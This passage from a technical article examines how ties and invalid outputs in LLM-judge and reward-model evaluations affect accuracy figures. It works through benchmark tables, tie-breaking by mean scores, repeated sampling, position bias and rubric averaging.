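| Motion Re-gen | new motion between frames kept from the original | 100 | 45.0 | 33 | 67.0 |
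| Attribute Edit | one detail of the prompt changed or removed | 98 | 66.2 | 5 | 70.0 |
| Reduced Steps | 8 rounds of noise removal during generation, not 50 | 84 | 80.0 | 4 | 83.4 |
| Aligned Weak Gen | same first frame, continued by a weaker generator | 98 | 54.8 | 29 | 76.8 |
| Weak Gen (5B) | same prompt, weaker generator | 98 | 86.3 | 3 | 89.2 |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | same prompt, smallest generator | 100 | 72.6 | 9 | 80.1 |
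| Average | | 96.4 | 58.0 | 21 | 71.3 |

The raters judged 45 pairs for each change and could call a pair a tie. They agreed with the intended order on 347 of 360 pairs, or 96.4%. They also saw 64 pairs that showed the same clip twice, and called every one a tie. Seven of the 13 disagreements were on Reduced Steps, where the difference is evidently harder to see.

Li and colleagues count ties as errors in their main results, reasoning that a tie fails to rank two answers when people can see a difference between them. They say that published benchmarks for reward models usually leave ties out, and they give results without ties in an appendix. The next table combines the two sets of averages and adds half-credit accuracy, which is strict accuracy plus half the tie rate.

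| Reward model | Tie rate | Strict accuracy (rank) | Decided-pair accuracy (rank) | Half-credit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0 | 73.3 (1) | 73.6 (1) | 73.3 |
| PickScore | 0 | 69.7 (2) | 69.7 (5) | 69.7 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2 | 68.4 (3) | 69.8 (4) | 69.4 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2 | 68.1 (4) | 69.5 (6) | 69.1 |
| VideoScore v1 | 7 | 66.2 (5) | 70.3 (3) | 69.7 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5 | 64.5 (6) | 67.5 (7) | 67.0 |
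| VisionReward | 21 | 58.0 (7) | 71.3 (2) | 68.5 |
| VideoScore2 | 27 | 47.9 (8) | 64.8 (8) | 61.4 |
| LiFT | 61 | 19.5 (9) | 50.7 (9) | 50.0 |

VisionReward ranks seventh if ties count as errors and second if they are left out. PickScore almost never ties, so its accuracy stays at 69.7%, but leaving ties out drops it from second to fifth as other models move past it. VisionReward is 11.7 points behind PickScore when ties count as errors, 1.2 points behind when they get half credit, and 1.6 points ahead when they are left out. With half credit, five models score between 68.5% and 69.7%, which is too close for their order to mean much.

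A scorer that ties on 61.3% of pairs, as LiFT does, and guesses on the rest would have a strict accuracy of 19.4%. LiFT's 19.5% is therefore at chance for its tie rate, though it is far below the 50% that Li and colleagues give as the chance level on their benchmark. LiFT is also at chance on the other two measures. Its lenient accuracy would be 80.8%, the highest of the nine models, which is a good reason not to count ties as successes when one answer is known to be better.

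The counting rule also affects what the benchmark seems to show about frame order. On Temporal Shuffle, Li and colleagues find six of the nine reward models at or below the 50% chance level. Leaving ties out or giving them half credit reduces that to four, because VideoScore v1 and VideoScore2 rise above 50%. But their main finding holds under all three rules. The best reward model gets about 61% of the shuffled pairs right, while people get them all right.

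### Averages over several kinds of pair

A benchmark's overall accuracy is often an average over categories, which causes a problem for decided-pair accuracy. The categories in IsoVRBench are eight changes with 1,000 pairs each, so averaging the eight strict accuracies gives the same number as pooling all 8,000 pairs. The same is true of half-credit accuracy and the tie rate. Averaging decided-pair accuracies can give a different number from pooling, because the number of decided pairs varies between changes.

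On Temporal Shuffle, VisionReward got 277 of the 1,000 pairs right and about 307 wrong, and tied on about 416. It decided about 580 pairs, compared with nearly 970 on Weak Gen (5B), but the two categories have equal weight in its published average of 71.3%. Pooling all the decided pairs would give more weight to the categories where VisionReward rarely ties, which are mostly the ones where it does well. Its decided-pair accuracy would then be about 73.6%, level with VideoReward in first place.

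For this reason, the half-credit figures in the table start from strict accuracy. They are still approximate because the published tie rates are rounded to whole percentages, which can shift a result by up to a quarter of a point. Starting from the decided-pair average of 71.3% instead would give VisionReward about 66.8%, nearly two points too low.

### Verdicts that nobody can read

Sometimes a scorer gives no usable verdict. An LLM judge may refuse to answer, leave out the score, or write on until it reaches its length limit. When Li and colleagues gave VideoScore2 more than 16 frames per video, it failed to produce a score for half of the clips because it kept repeating a closing tag. These cases are a fourth outcome. With I for the number of invalid outputs, the total becomes

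N = W + T + L + I.

The formulas for strict and half-credit accuracy still work with this larger N, and they give invalid outputs no credit. Decided-pair accuracy excludes invalid outputs, along with ties. Giving them half credit, on the argument that a user who gets no verdict can toss a coin, would let a judge that produced only gibberish score 50%. It would also make a software fault look the same as two answers that the judge can't tell apart.

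Ties and missing judgments are easy to mix up. Both UnifiedReward models in the table gave no judgment on 78 pairs, or about 1%. The gap between their strict and decided-pair results implies they left about 2% of pairs undecided, so roughly half of their published "tie rate" must be missing judgments. Giving those pairs no credit would lower both models' half-credit accuracy by about half a point.

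A failure can even produce real ties. With more than 16 frames, LiFT's input was too long for the prompt to fit, and every clip got the top score. A tester who didn't look at the outputs would record a tie on every pair and, with half credit for ties, an accuracy of 50%. Li and colleagues left these runs out.

### Reporting coverage beside accuracy

*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) counts both ties and invalid outputs as errors, but gives enough detail to work out the other measures. It reports coverage, the share of pairs on which the judge picks a winner, (W + L)/N. Strict accuracy is coverage multiplied by decided-pair accuracy.

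Their own method, GSR, has a judge assess each criterion in a rubric and then combines the verdicts by fixed rules. They compared it with three other rubric methods, including TICK and CheckEval, which have the judge work through a checklist. The table shows each method's results, in percent, on 2,575 MT-Bench pairs with the same judge model. The half-credit column is computed from the other figures and gives no credit for invalid outputs.

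| Method | Strict | Decided pairs | Coverage | Tie rate | Invalid | Half-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSR | 80.63 | 80.73 | 99.87 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 80.6 |
| OpenRubric | 79.86 | 79.86 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 79.9 |
| CheckEval | 65.28 | 85.05 | 76.74 | 22.74 | 0.52 | 76.7 |
| TICK | 54.10 | 84.36 | 64.13 | 34.66 | 1.21 | 71.4 |

GSR is best on strict accuracy, more than 26 points ahead of TICK. On decided pairs, both checklist methods beat GSR by about four points. When ties get half credit, GSR is still best, but its lead over TICK falls to nine points. The pattern is the same on the researchers' other benchmark, RubricBench, where the checklist methods tie on about a fifth of the pairs.

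GSR's tie rate is zero partly because Chen and colleagues record its unresolved comparisons as abstentions, in the invalid column, while they count the other methods' ties as ties. This makes little difference here, because GSR leaves only 0.13% of pairs undecided, but it could be very misleading for a method that often failed to reach a decision.

The checklist methods' high accuracy on decided pairs doesn't prove that they are better judges, because they may be deciding the easier pairs and tying on the harder ones. A fair test would compare all the methods on the same pairs. Strict accuracy, on the other hand, may underrate the checklist methods, since a judge that ties might still do better than chance if it had to choose. To match GSR's 80.63%, TICK would have to get about 77% of its tied pairs right, and CheckEval about 68%. Chen and colleagues didn't force either method to choose,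 so their results don't show whether either would match GSR.

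## Why do judges give two different answers the same score?

Whether a judge would beat chance if it had to choose between tied answers depends on what caused the tie. Sometimes the judge has no preference. Often it slightly favours one answer, but that preference is lost when the tester reduces the judge's output to a single score or verdict.

### Few scores, unevenly used

A judge that can only pass or fail an answer has to tie whenever both answers pass. Suppose a judge has K possible scores and gives score k to a share p_k of all answers. If it scores two answers independently, they tie with probability

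P(tie) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K².

The sum is smallest, at 1/K, when the judge uses each of its K scores equally often. That is a tie rate of 50% for pass or fail, 20% on a five-point scale and 10% on a ten-point scale. Real pairs can tie less often than this when the answers differ greatly in quality, or more often when they are very alike, such as a good answer and its damaged copy.

Judges rarely use a scale evenly. If a judge with a ten-point scale gives half of all answers a 9, 30% an 8, 10% a 7, and 5% each a 10 and a 6, the tie probability is 35.5%. An evenly used three-point scale would do slightly better. Sood, in *score signs*, warns that judges' scales can compress near the top, and that a judge may still be good at saying which of two answers is better. This is a warning rather than a measurement, and not all judges crowd at the top. In the FBI tests with a reference answer, Llama-3-70B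 rarely gave a 10 at all. Crowding has the same effect wherever on the scale it happens. (Averaging over several criteria changes the set of possible scores, as the next section explains.)

### When the prompt offers a tie

In pairwise judging, the judge can declare a tie if the prompt allows it. How often it does so depends partly on how readily it uses the option, which has little to do with how well it can tell answers apart. The Bradley-Terry-Davidson model separates the two. It adds ties to the Bradley-Terry formula, and Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, use it to combine repeated verdicts. If d is the difference in strength between answers A and B, and ν (nu) is the readiness to declare a tie, then

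P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν).

With ν = 0 there are no ties, and the first line is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. Take a pair with d = 1, where A is the better answer. At ν = 1 the judge picks A 51% of the time, ties 31% of the time and picks B 19% of the time. At ν = 2 these become 39%, 47% and 14%. Decided-pair accuracy is 73% in both cases, because ν doesn't affect the ratio of right to wrong verdicts. Strict accuracy falls from 51% to 39%, although the judge can tell the answers apart just as well. Slightly rewording the tie option could therefore change a judge's strict accuracy considerably.

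### Why reward models seldom tie

A scalar reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers the model uses to represent the text, so two different texts almost always get different scores. Each training pair also has a winner, so training pushes the two scores apart when they are equal.

Exact ties can still happen because many models run in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits. Between 4 and 8 it can represent only steps of 1/32, and between 16 and 32 only steps of 1/8, so two scores near 20 can easily round to the same value. Computing the final score in 32-bit precision avoids most of these ties. Ties also occur when the software cuts both responses off at a maximum length and they differ only after that point.

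When a reward model scores one answer only 0.001 higher than another, its choice may be no more accurate than a random guess, so a reward model that never ties isn't necessarily better at detecting differences in quality than a judge that often does.

### The most likely score and the mean score

Before an LLM judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or number). Testers usually take the most likely score, the mode of this distribution. They can instead take the mean, which is each score multiplied by its probability and added up:

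mean score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + K × p(K).

The probabilities usually have to be rescaled first so that they add up to 1, since the model gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores. Here is an invented example on a ten-point scale.

| Response | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Worse | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.5 |

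Both responses score 8 if we take the mode of the judge's score distribution. The mean puts the better response ahead by 0.6, because the rest of the distribution is mostly above 8 for that response and below 8 for the worse one.

The mean can also produce ties or mislead. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a three-point scale on which one answer is equally likely to get a 1 or a 3 and another is certain to get a 2, so both have a mean of 2. The mean can also put two answers in the wrong order when the mode puts them in the right one. For instance, if the judge most often gives the better answer a 9 but sometimes gives it a 5, the 5s can pull its mean below that of the worse answer.

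### What the mean recovers from tied pairs

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mean and the mode on judges including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They used half-credit accuracy, which gives 1 point for a correct order, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a wrong order. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The mode produced more ties than any other method they tested, and it had the lowest accuracy even among methods that also yield only a limited set of scores. Methods that also lower an answer's score for uncertainty in that score often improved the results.

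Their most informative test uses only pairs on which the mode tied. The mode gets 50% on those pairs by definition, while the mean ordered 69 to 73% of them correctly. The table shows how often the mode tied and the effect on accuracy if using the mean changes only the tied pairs.

| Judge | Scale | Tie rate of the mode | Equally used scores that would tie this often | Gain in half-credit accuracy from the mean |
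|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 points | 17% | 5.9 | 3.2–3.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 99 points | 20% | 5.0 | 3.8–4.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 points | 35% | 2.9 | 6.7–8.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 points | 24% | 4.2 | 4.6–5.5 points |

The judges had a preference in many of the tied pairs, and it was right much more often than chance. The rate is close to the one implied by Hanley and McNeil's fitted curve, in which their reader of medical scans would get about two thirds of tied pairs right. Many of the judges' ties therefore result more from how testers read the score than from the judge's inability to tell the answers apart. The preferences are weak, though, and wrong on more than a quarter of the tied pairs.

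The benefit of the mean would look much larger under strict accuracy. For GPT-4o on the nine-point scale, ordering 69 to 73% of the ties correctly would add about 12 points, but breaking the ties at random would add 8.5.

### Why a longer scale didn't help GPT-4o

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B still tied often when the scale grew from 9 to 99 points. GPT-4o tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than on the 9-point scale, while Llama-3.1-8B's ties fell from 35% to 24%. Two independent scores spread evenly over 99 values would match only about 1% of the time. GPT-4o tied about as often as a judge using just five scores equally, though this comparison is rough because two answers to one prompt tend to get similar scores.

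The likely reason is that GPT-4o mostly used a few scores, perhaps round numbers such as 80 and 90, as human graders do with marks out of 100. A longer scale reduces ties only if the judge's most likely score moves in small steps. The mean of the judge's score distribution can differ even when the most likely score is the same. For example, 85 may be the most likely score for both answers, but if one has more probability on 90 and the other on 80, their means differ.

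Liu and colleagues tested small judges with scales ending at 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100, and found that each scale was best for at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset. They measured how well the scores ranked answers compared with human ratings. The mean beat the mode in most of the runs they could compare. They left out runs in which a judge gave every answer the same score, because the correlation with human ratings is then undefined. Those runs have the most ties, so the comparison may understate the advantage of the mean.

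A finer scale can also improve accuracy in ways other than breaking ties. In one experiment, a system that pools three judges ordered 63.7% of MT-Bench pairs correctly on a five-point scale and 72.0% on a ten-point one. On pairs of summaries, its accuracy rose from 51.4% to 59.9%. The system's final scores are means with many decimal places and should seldom be equal on either scale, so having fewer ties can hardly explain gains this large.

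### Written reasoning narrows the distribution

Many judging prompts ask for reasoning before the score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this often makes the distribution of scores much narrower, so the mean is close to the mode and using it does little to break ties. When the judges scored responses one at a time, removing the reasoning raised the mean's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, and the mode's by 1.4 points.

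The narrowing makes sense, because the judge chooses its score after reading its own argument. If it has just written that an answer is accurate but leaves out one minor point, an 8 may be almost certain. Another run might have produced a harsher argument and an almost certain 7. Writing r for the reasoning, the judge's overall distribution is

P(score) = sum over all r of P(r) × P(score given r).

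A single run shows only the last factor, for one r. Suppose 60% of the judge's possible arguments lead to an 8 and 40% to a 7. The overall mean is 7.6, but in any one run almost all the token probability will be on one score, which makes the judge look more certain than it is.

Reasoning doesn't always make judges worse. In FBI, asking GPT-4-Turbo for an explanation made it change its score more often on damaged answers, but also on harmless edits. On a hard mathematical problem, a judge may need to work through the steps to find an error. In such cases, running the judge several times can recover some of the lost spread in scores.

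### Sampling the same judge several times

Repeated sampling also works when the judge's provider doesn't disclose token probabilities. In the ten-point example above, suppose the tester draws one random score for each response instead of taking the most likely one. The better response scores higher 53% of the time, the two tie 33.5% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 13.5% of the time. If the tester averages ten scores for each response, the better one has the higher average about 96% of the time. This takes 20 runs instead of two.

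Averaging helps here because the judge gives the better response a higher mean score. If the worse response had the higher mean, averaging more samples would make the wrong order more likely.

In pairwise judging, testers often combine repeated verdicts by majority vote. Dadkhahi and colleagues argue that this and other common rules are inconsistent when ties are allowed. Consider two pairs, each judged ten times:

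| Pair | Votes for A | Votes for B | Tie votes | Most common verdict | A's share of decided votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | A wins | 57% |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | tie | 100% |

Under the most common verdict, A wins the first pair, where the judge was badly split, but the second pair is a tie, even though every vote that wasn't a tie went to A. If the tester knows that one answer is better and only wants to know which one the judge prefers, it makes more sense to compare the votes for A with those for B, in which case A wins both pairs.

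Dadkhahi and colleagues study a harder task, where a tie may be the correct verdict. Their method uses the margin between A and B among the decided votes and the share of votes that are decided. It fits the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model to them, so it can treat a narrow lead differently from a strong consensus. In the second pair above, most votes are ties and the decided votes all favor the same response, and the right verdict depends on how readily this judge declares a tie.

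### Combining several judges

Different judges can also break each other's ties, but they are useful only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues combined six small judges of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found an average correlation of 0.78 between their errors. If m judges have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them leaves a share

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

of the original error variance. With six judges and ρ = 0.78, that is about 82%. Even an unlimited number of such judges would leave 78%. A combined score will seldom tie exactly, but much of what separates the answers may then be an error that the judges share.

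Their system, JudgeMoE, combines the judges' full score distributions and then takes the mean. It learns how much weight to give each judge on each answer. Across ten test settings, its average rank correlation with human ratings (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.383. The best single judge in each setting averaged 0.341, and weighting all the judges equally did worse, at 0.304. JudgeMoE's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant in the ten settings, but it remained when the researchers added six more, averaging 0.039 across all 16. A larger judge can still be the better choice. In the four settings where the researchers compared them, DeepSeek-V3.2 alone averaged 0.571 and JudgeMoE averaged 0.497.

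Equal weights work badly partly because the system multiplies the judges' probabilities instead of adding them. Suppose two judges give a score of 4 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 3 a probability of 0.3, while a third gives them 0.001 and 0.3. The 4 has the higher average, 0.40 to 0.30, but multiplying makes the 3 far more likely because the third judge's probability for the 4 is close to zero. On translations rated from 1 to 5, the equally weighted pool had a correlation of 0.002 with human ratings. Keeping two judges and retraining the system raised this to 0.165, compared with 0.141 for the best judge alone.

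*Who can we trust?* (2026) similarly argues against weighting judges equally in pairwise judging. Averaging the judges' probabilities before ranking the answers gives a noisy judge as much weight as a consistent one. Its method estimates each judge's reliability while computing the ranking, and one reliability value per judge was often enough.

### Opposite verdicts when the order is swapped

In pairwise judging, many ties arise because testers show the judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better than B when A comes first and a 45% chance when A comes second. It picks A the first time and B the second, so the tester records a tie.

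In a simple model, a judge has an underlying preference d for A and a bias b towards whichever answer comes first. It picks A when A comes first if d + b is positive, and when A comes second if d − b is positive. The two verdicts contradict each other whenever b is larger in magnitude than d. Counting contradictory verdicts as ties therefore produces ties on close pairs, and many of them if the judge has a strong position bias.

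Averaging the two preferences, instead of comparing the verdicts, cancels the bias and leaves d. In the example, the average probability is 57.5%, so A wins. As with the mean score, the tie came from rounding too early, in this case by turning each preference into a verdict. Real position bias may vary with the answers, and then averaging removes only part of it.

The *Open Rubric System* computes a numerical preference with the two answers in each order, but labels the pair "Same" if the preferences contradict each other. Its developers do this to keep ambiguous comparisons out of the training signal, and they consider majority voting too compute-intensive during training. The table shows the percentage of "Same" verdicts for the smallest and largest Qwen judges they tested. PPE's Chinese section consists of real users' preferences, and RM-Bench tests subtle differences in content.

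| Judge | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.1 | 26.9 | 28.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 7.4 | 10.6 | 20.1 | 6.3 |

When the larger judge compared answers during reinforcement learning, the share was even higher, rising from about 30% at the start to 45% by step 70. The developers attribute this to the answers being similar, since they all come from the same language model.

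These ties also affect the system's accuracy figures. The smaller judge has a reported accuracy of 92.4% on RM-Bench, but if it tied on 15.1% of comparisons, it can't have ordered more than 84.9% correctly. Half credit for ties would bring the total to 92.4% only if the judge made almost no errors, so the developers probably left ties out or counted them as successes. If ties counted as errors, the smaller judge's accuracy would be about 78% in the first case and 77% in the second, while the larger judge's would fall from the reported 93.0% to about 86% in either case. The developers describe the two judges as essentially equal on this benchmark, but by this measure the larger one leads by about eight points.

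## What does averaging over a rubric do to ties and accuracy?

Many judges score a response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the tester writes, such as "gives the correct dose". The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the average of these verdicts is the rubric-averaged score. Averaging can also erase a judge's preference, because the judge may detect the damage in a copy and still give both versions the same average.

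### From verdicts to a score

Write vᵢ = 1 if the judge decides that the response meets criterion i, and vᵢ = 0 if not. With k criteria that count equally, the score is

score = (v₁ + … + v_k) / k.

If criterion i is worth wᵢ points, it becomes

score = (w₁v₁ + … + w_k v_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k).

Some rubrics also have negative items, which describe faults and take points away. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) subtracts these points from the points earned, then divides by the total of the positive points only. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis and 3 for advising a follow-up visit, and deducts 4 for a dangerous dose. A faultless response that earns all 8 points scores 8/8 = 1. The same response with a dangerous dose added scores (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5.

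Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn each fault into a criterion that earns points, 4 in this case, when the response avoids it. The two scores are then 12/12 = 1 and 8/12 = 0.67. If a rubric has P positive points and N penalty points, this score equals (P × the other method's score + N)/(P + N). Both methods therefore rank responses to the same prompt identically, including ties, as long as the judge's verdicts don't change. Setting negative scores to zero would break this, because all responses that scored below zero would then tie.

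The wording of a rubric item may affect the judge, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges favour their own responses more on negative items than on positive ones.

### One criterion is worth 1/k

A rubric with k equally weighted yes-or-no criteria has only k + 1 possible scores: 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. Most examples in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) have four to six criteria, so they allow only five to seven scores. A ten-item rubric has 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts but only 11 possible scores, and 252 of the patterns give 0.5.

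Damage to one criterion lowers the score by 1/k if the judge notices it. If the judge misses it and its other verdicts stay the same, the two scores are exactly equal. (FBI's rubric prompts worked differently, with scores from 1 to 3 instead of yes-or-no verdicts.)

Responses that aren't copies of each other also tie often, because their scores cluster. If two responses each have an independent 0.8 probability of meeting each of ten criteria, they tie 22% of the time. A judge that uses four or five scores equally often ties at about the same rate. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reports ties between weighted scores for different responses to the same prompt. In groups of eight responses, 5.8% of pairs tied on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts.

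### A worked example with ten criteria

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and a copy of a good response is damaged on one of them. With probability 0.8, the judge passes the original and fails the copy on that criterion. Otherwise it passes both. The two responses deserve the same verdicts on the other nine criteria, but the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability 0.02, independently for each response.

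If the judge made no errors on the other nine criteria, the original would win 80% of the time and tie 20% of the time. But on any one of the nine, errors have a 0.98 × 0.02 = 1.96% chance of putting the original ahead and the same chance of putting the copy ahead. Across all nine, the two responses are level in 71.9% of pairs. Each response is ahead by exactly one criterion in 13.0% of pairs and by two or more in 1.1%.

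| | Share of pairs | Original wins | Tie | Copy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage noticed | 80% | 85.9% | 13.0% | 1.1% |
| Damage missed | 20% | 14.1% | 71.9% | 14.1% |
| All pairs | 100% | 71.6% | 24.7% | 3.7% |

The judge's strict accuracy is therefore 71.6%, its half-credit accuracy 83.9% and its decided-pair accuracy 95.1%. All three differ from the 80% rate at which it detects damage. In about 42% of the ties, the judge detects the damage, but an error on an undamaged criterion cancels the difference. In 2.8% of all pairs, the original scores higher even though the judge misses the damage.

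For other values, let c be the probability that the judge notices the damage. Let P₀ be the probability that the other criteria leave the two responses level, and P₁ the probability that they put the copy exactly one ahead. Then

strict accuracy = ½ + (c − ½)P₀

half-credit accuracy = ½ + (c/2)(P₀ + P₁).

More errors on the undamaged criteria make P₀ smaller. If the judge detects damage less than half the time, c − ½ is negative, so a smaller P₀ raises strict accuracy, because the errors break ties at random. Half-credit accuracy always falls as these errors become more common.

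### Longer rubrics and noisier verdicts

The next table keeps the 80% chance of noticing the damage and varies the number of criteria and the error rate on the undamaged ones. All results are percentages.

| Criteria | Error rate | Wins (strict) | Ties | Losses | Half-credit | Decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 75.7 | 22.7 | 1.6 | 87.0 | 97.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 71.6 | 24.7 | 3.7 | 83.9 | 95.1 |
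| 20 | 2 | 66.1 | 26.2 | 7.7 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 70.8 | 25.2 | 4.0 | 83.4 | 94.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 64.7 | 26.4 | 8.9 | 77.9 | 87.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 59.6 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 71.6 | 78.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 65.5 | 26.8 | 7.7 | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 60.0 | 24.6 | 15.4 | 72.3 | 79.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 66.3 | 70.3 |

As noise increases, the tie rate stays between 19% and 27%, while losses rise from 1.6% to 24.0%. At low noise, a typical error turns a win into a tie. At higher noise, several errors often shift the score in the same direction, turning wins and ties into losses. A stable tie rate therefore doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are reliable.

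If the judge's error rate is e, it gives the two responses different verdicts on an average of 2(k − 1)e(1 − e) undamaged criteria. That average is about 0.7 both for five criteria with 10% errors and for 20 criteria with 2% errors, and those two rows are nearly the same. So adding criteria that the damage doesn't affect makes the judge look worse, even if the judge notices the damage just as often.

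Real error rates can be much higher than 2%. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges on IFEval, whose criteria a program can check, such as "no commas". The judges were wrong on 9 to 19% of verdicts. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, they disagreed with a majority vote of five judges on 6 to 29% of verdicts.

But these rates overstate the noise in a test with damaged copies, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads a criterion will often misread it for both the original and the copy, so the error cancels out. A tester can measure the remaining noise by counting how often the two versions get different verdicts on undamaged criteria. In the ten-item example, the verdicts differ on 3.9% of those criteria.

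Damage can also affect more than one criterion. A response with a false date may fail both "gives the correct date" and "contains no factual errors", which lowers its score by 2/k and makes a tie less likely. This overlap helps the judge in this test, but it means the rubric counts one mistake twice.

### Breaking ties without noticing more

Changing the weights changes which responses tie. Each prompt in PointRubric, a dataset by Xie and colleagues, has two strict requirements worth 3 points each and four general quality criteria worth 1 point each. The weighted total can take 11 values, compared with seven if all the criteria counted equally. But weights can also create ties. A response that fails one strict requirement and a response that fails three quality criteria both get 7 points out of 10, although the first meets five criteria and the second meets three.

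There may be good reasons for such weights, but if a judge misses the damage and gives both versions the same verdict on every criterion, the versions tie under any weights.

Weights can still raise strict accuracy just by breaking ties. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested two judges on PointRubric and measured how often each ranked a whole group of responses correctly. When they scored responses by counting yes verdicts, using the benchmark's weights instead of equal ones raised this share by 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points. The weights improved agreement with an unweighted ranking, because the test based the correct order on the number of criteria each response met.

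Yazdani and colleagues break ties with item response theory, a method from exam design. The method treats each criterion like an exam question with its own difficulty, then estimates the quality level that best explains which criteria a response passes and fails. The result depends on the assumed curve linking quality to the chance of passing. They compared two common curves on pairs of responses that met the same number of criteria, using the same verdicts and estimated difficulties for both curves. A curve based on the normal distribution broke the tie in 83.3% of pairs on medical prompts and 39.3% on science prompts, while the logistic curve broke none.

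Passing a hard criterion may well be better evidence of quality than passing an easy one, but whether it counts for more here depends on the choice of curve. Most pairs that stayed tied under the normal curve probably had identical verdicts. If so, most of the science pairs that tied on the number of criteria met were pairs the judge hadn't told apart on any criterion.

Computer arithmetic can break ties by accident. Suppose three criteria have weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. One response meets the first two and another meets only the third, so both should score 0.3. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and the first response wins. Using whole-number points (1, 2 and 3) avoids the problem. Rounding the final score can also create false ties. With 30 criteria, 27 passes and 26 passes both round to 0.9 at one decimal place.

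Averaging repeated runs also breaks ties, but only some of the resulting gain in accuracy is real. Suppose the judge in the ten-item example goes through the rubric three times, with new random errors each time, and the tester averages the results. Suppose also that the judge detects the same 80% of the damage on every run and always misses the rest. On the pairs where it misses the damage, ties fall from 72% to 45%, and the pairs that no longer tie split evenly between right and wrong. Strict accuracy on these pairs therefore rises from 14% to 28%, even though the judge still misses the damage in all of them.

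On pairs where the judge detects the damage, averaging raises the original's win rate from 86% to 99%, because the random errors become small compared with the effect of the damage. Over all pairs, strict accuracy rises from 71.6% to 84.7% and half-credit accuracy from 83.9% to 89.5%. More runs can't raise half-credit accuracy above 90% here, but they can if the judge sometimes detects on one run what it missed on another.

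Testers sometimes create ties on purpose. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) let human judges declare ties, so it also treated small differences between rubric scores as ties. It chose the cut-off that made the scores tie about as often as the judges did.

### When graded verdicts help

A judge can also rate each criterion on a scale, or the tester can use the judge's confidence in each yes or no. Either method breaks most ties and may capture information that yes-or-no verdicts lose.

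The accuracy gained by averaging over a rubric varies. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a judge that first checks strict rules and then scores broader principles from 0 to 100. On several benchmarks, 41 to 42% of pairs tied on the rules, and the average principle score favoured the better response in 58 to 59% of those ties. Using this score to break the ties adds about 24 points to strict accuracy, but tossing a coin would add about 21. Half-credit accuracy rises by only about 3.5 points.

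Fan and colleagues found larger gains. For each criterion, they used the judge's log-odds, log P(yes) − log P(no), to measure its confidence that the response meets the criterion. They then compared the pairwise accuracy (in percent) of three ways to turn the same judgments into a score. RubricHub-6 is a second dataset, with six responses to each prompt and 16 criteria.

| Judge and dataset | Count of yes verdicts | Mean probability of yes | Mean log-odds |
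|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 74.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 73.8 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 91.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 93.4 |

Fan and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the better response scores strictly higher, so ties count as errors. They note that counting yes verdicts produces many ties, but they don't give the tie rates. They also report how often the top-scoring response in a group is truly one of the best, and on that measure responses tied for first share the credit.

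For Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric, the advantage of log-odds over counting shrinks from 5.9 points in pairwise accuracy to 1.1 points in this second measure, so most of Qwen's gain may come from how ties are counted. For Mistral-7B, the advantage is about 19 points in both measures. The smaller judge's confidence seems to contain a lot of information that its yes-or-no verdicts lose. For example, a judge that says yes too readily may still give "yes" a higher probability when the response deserves it.

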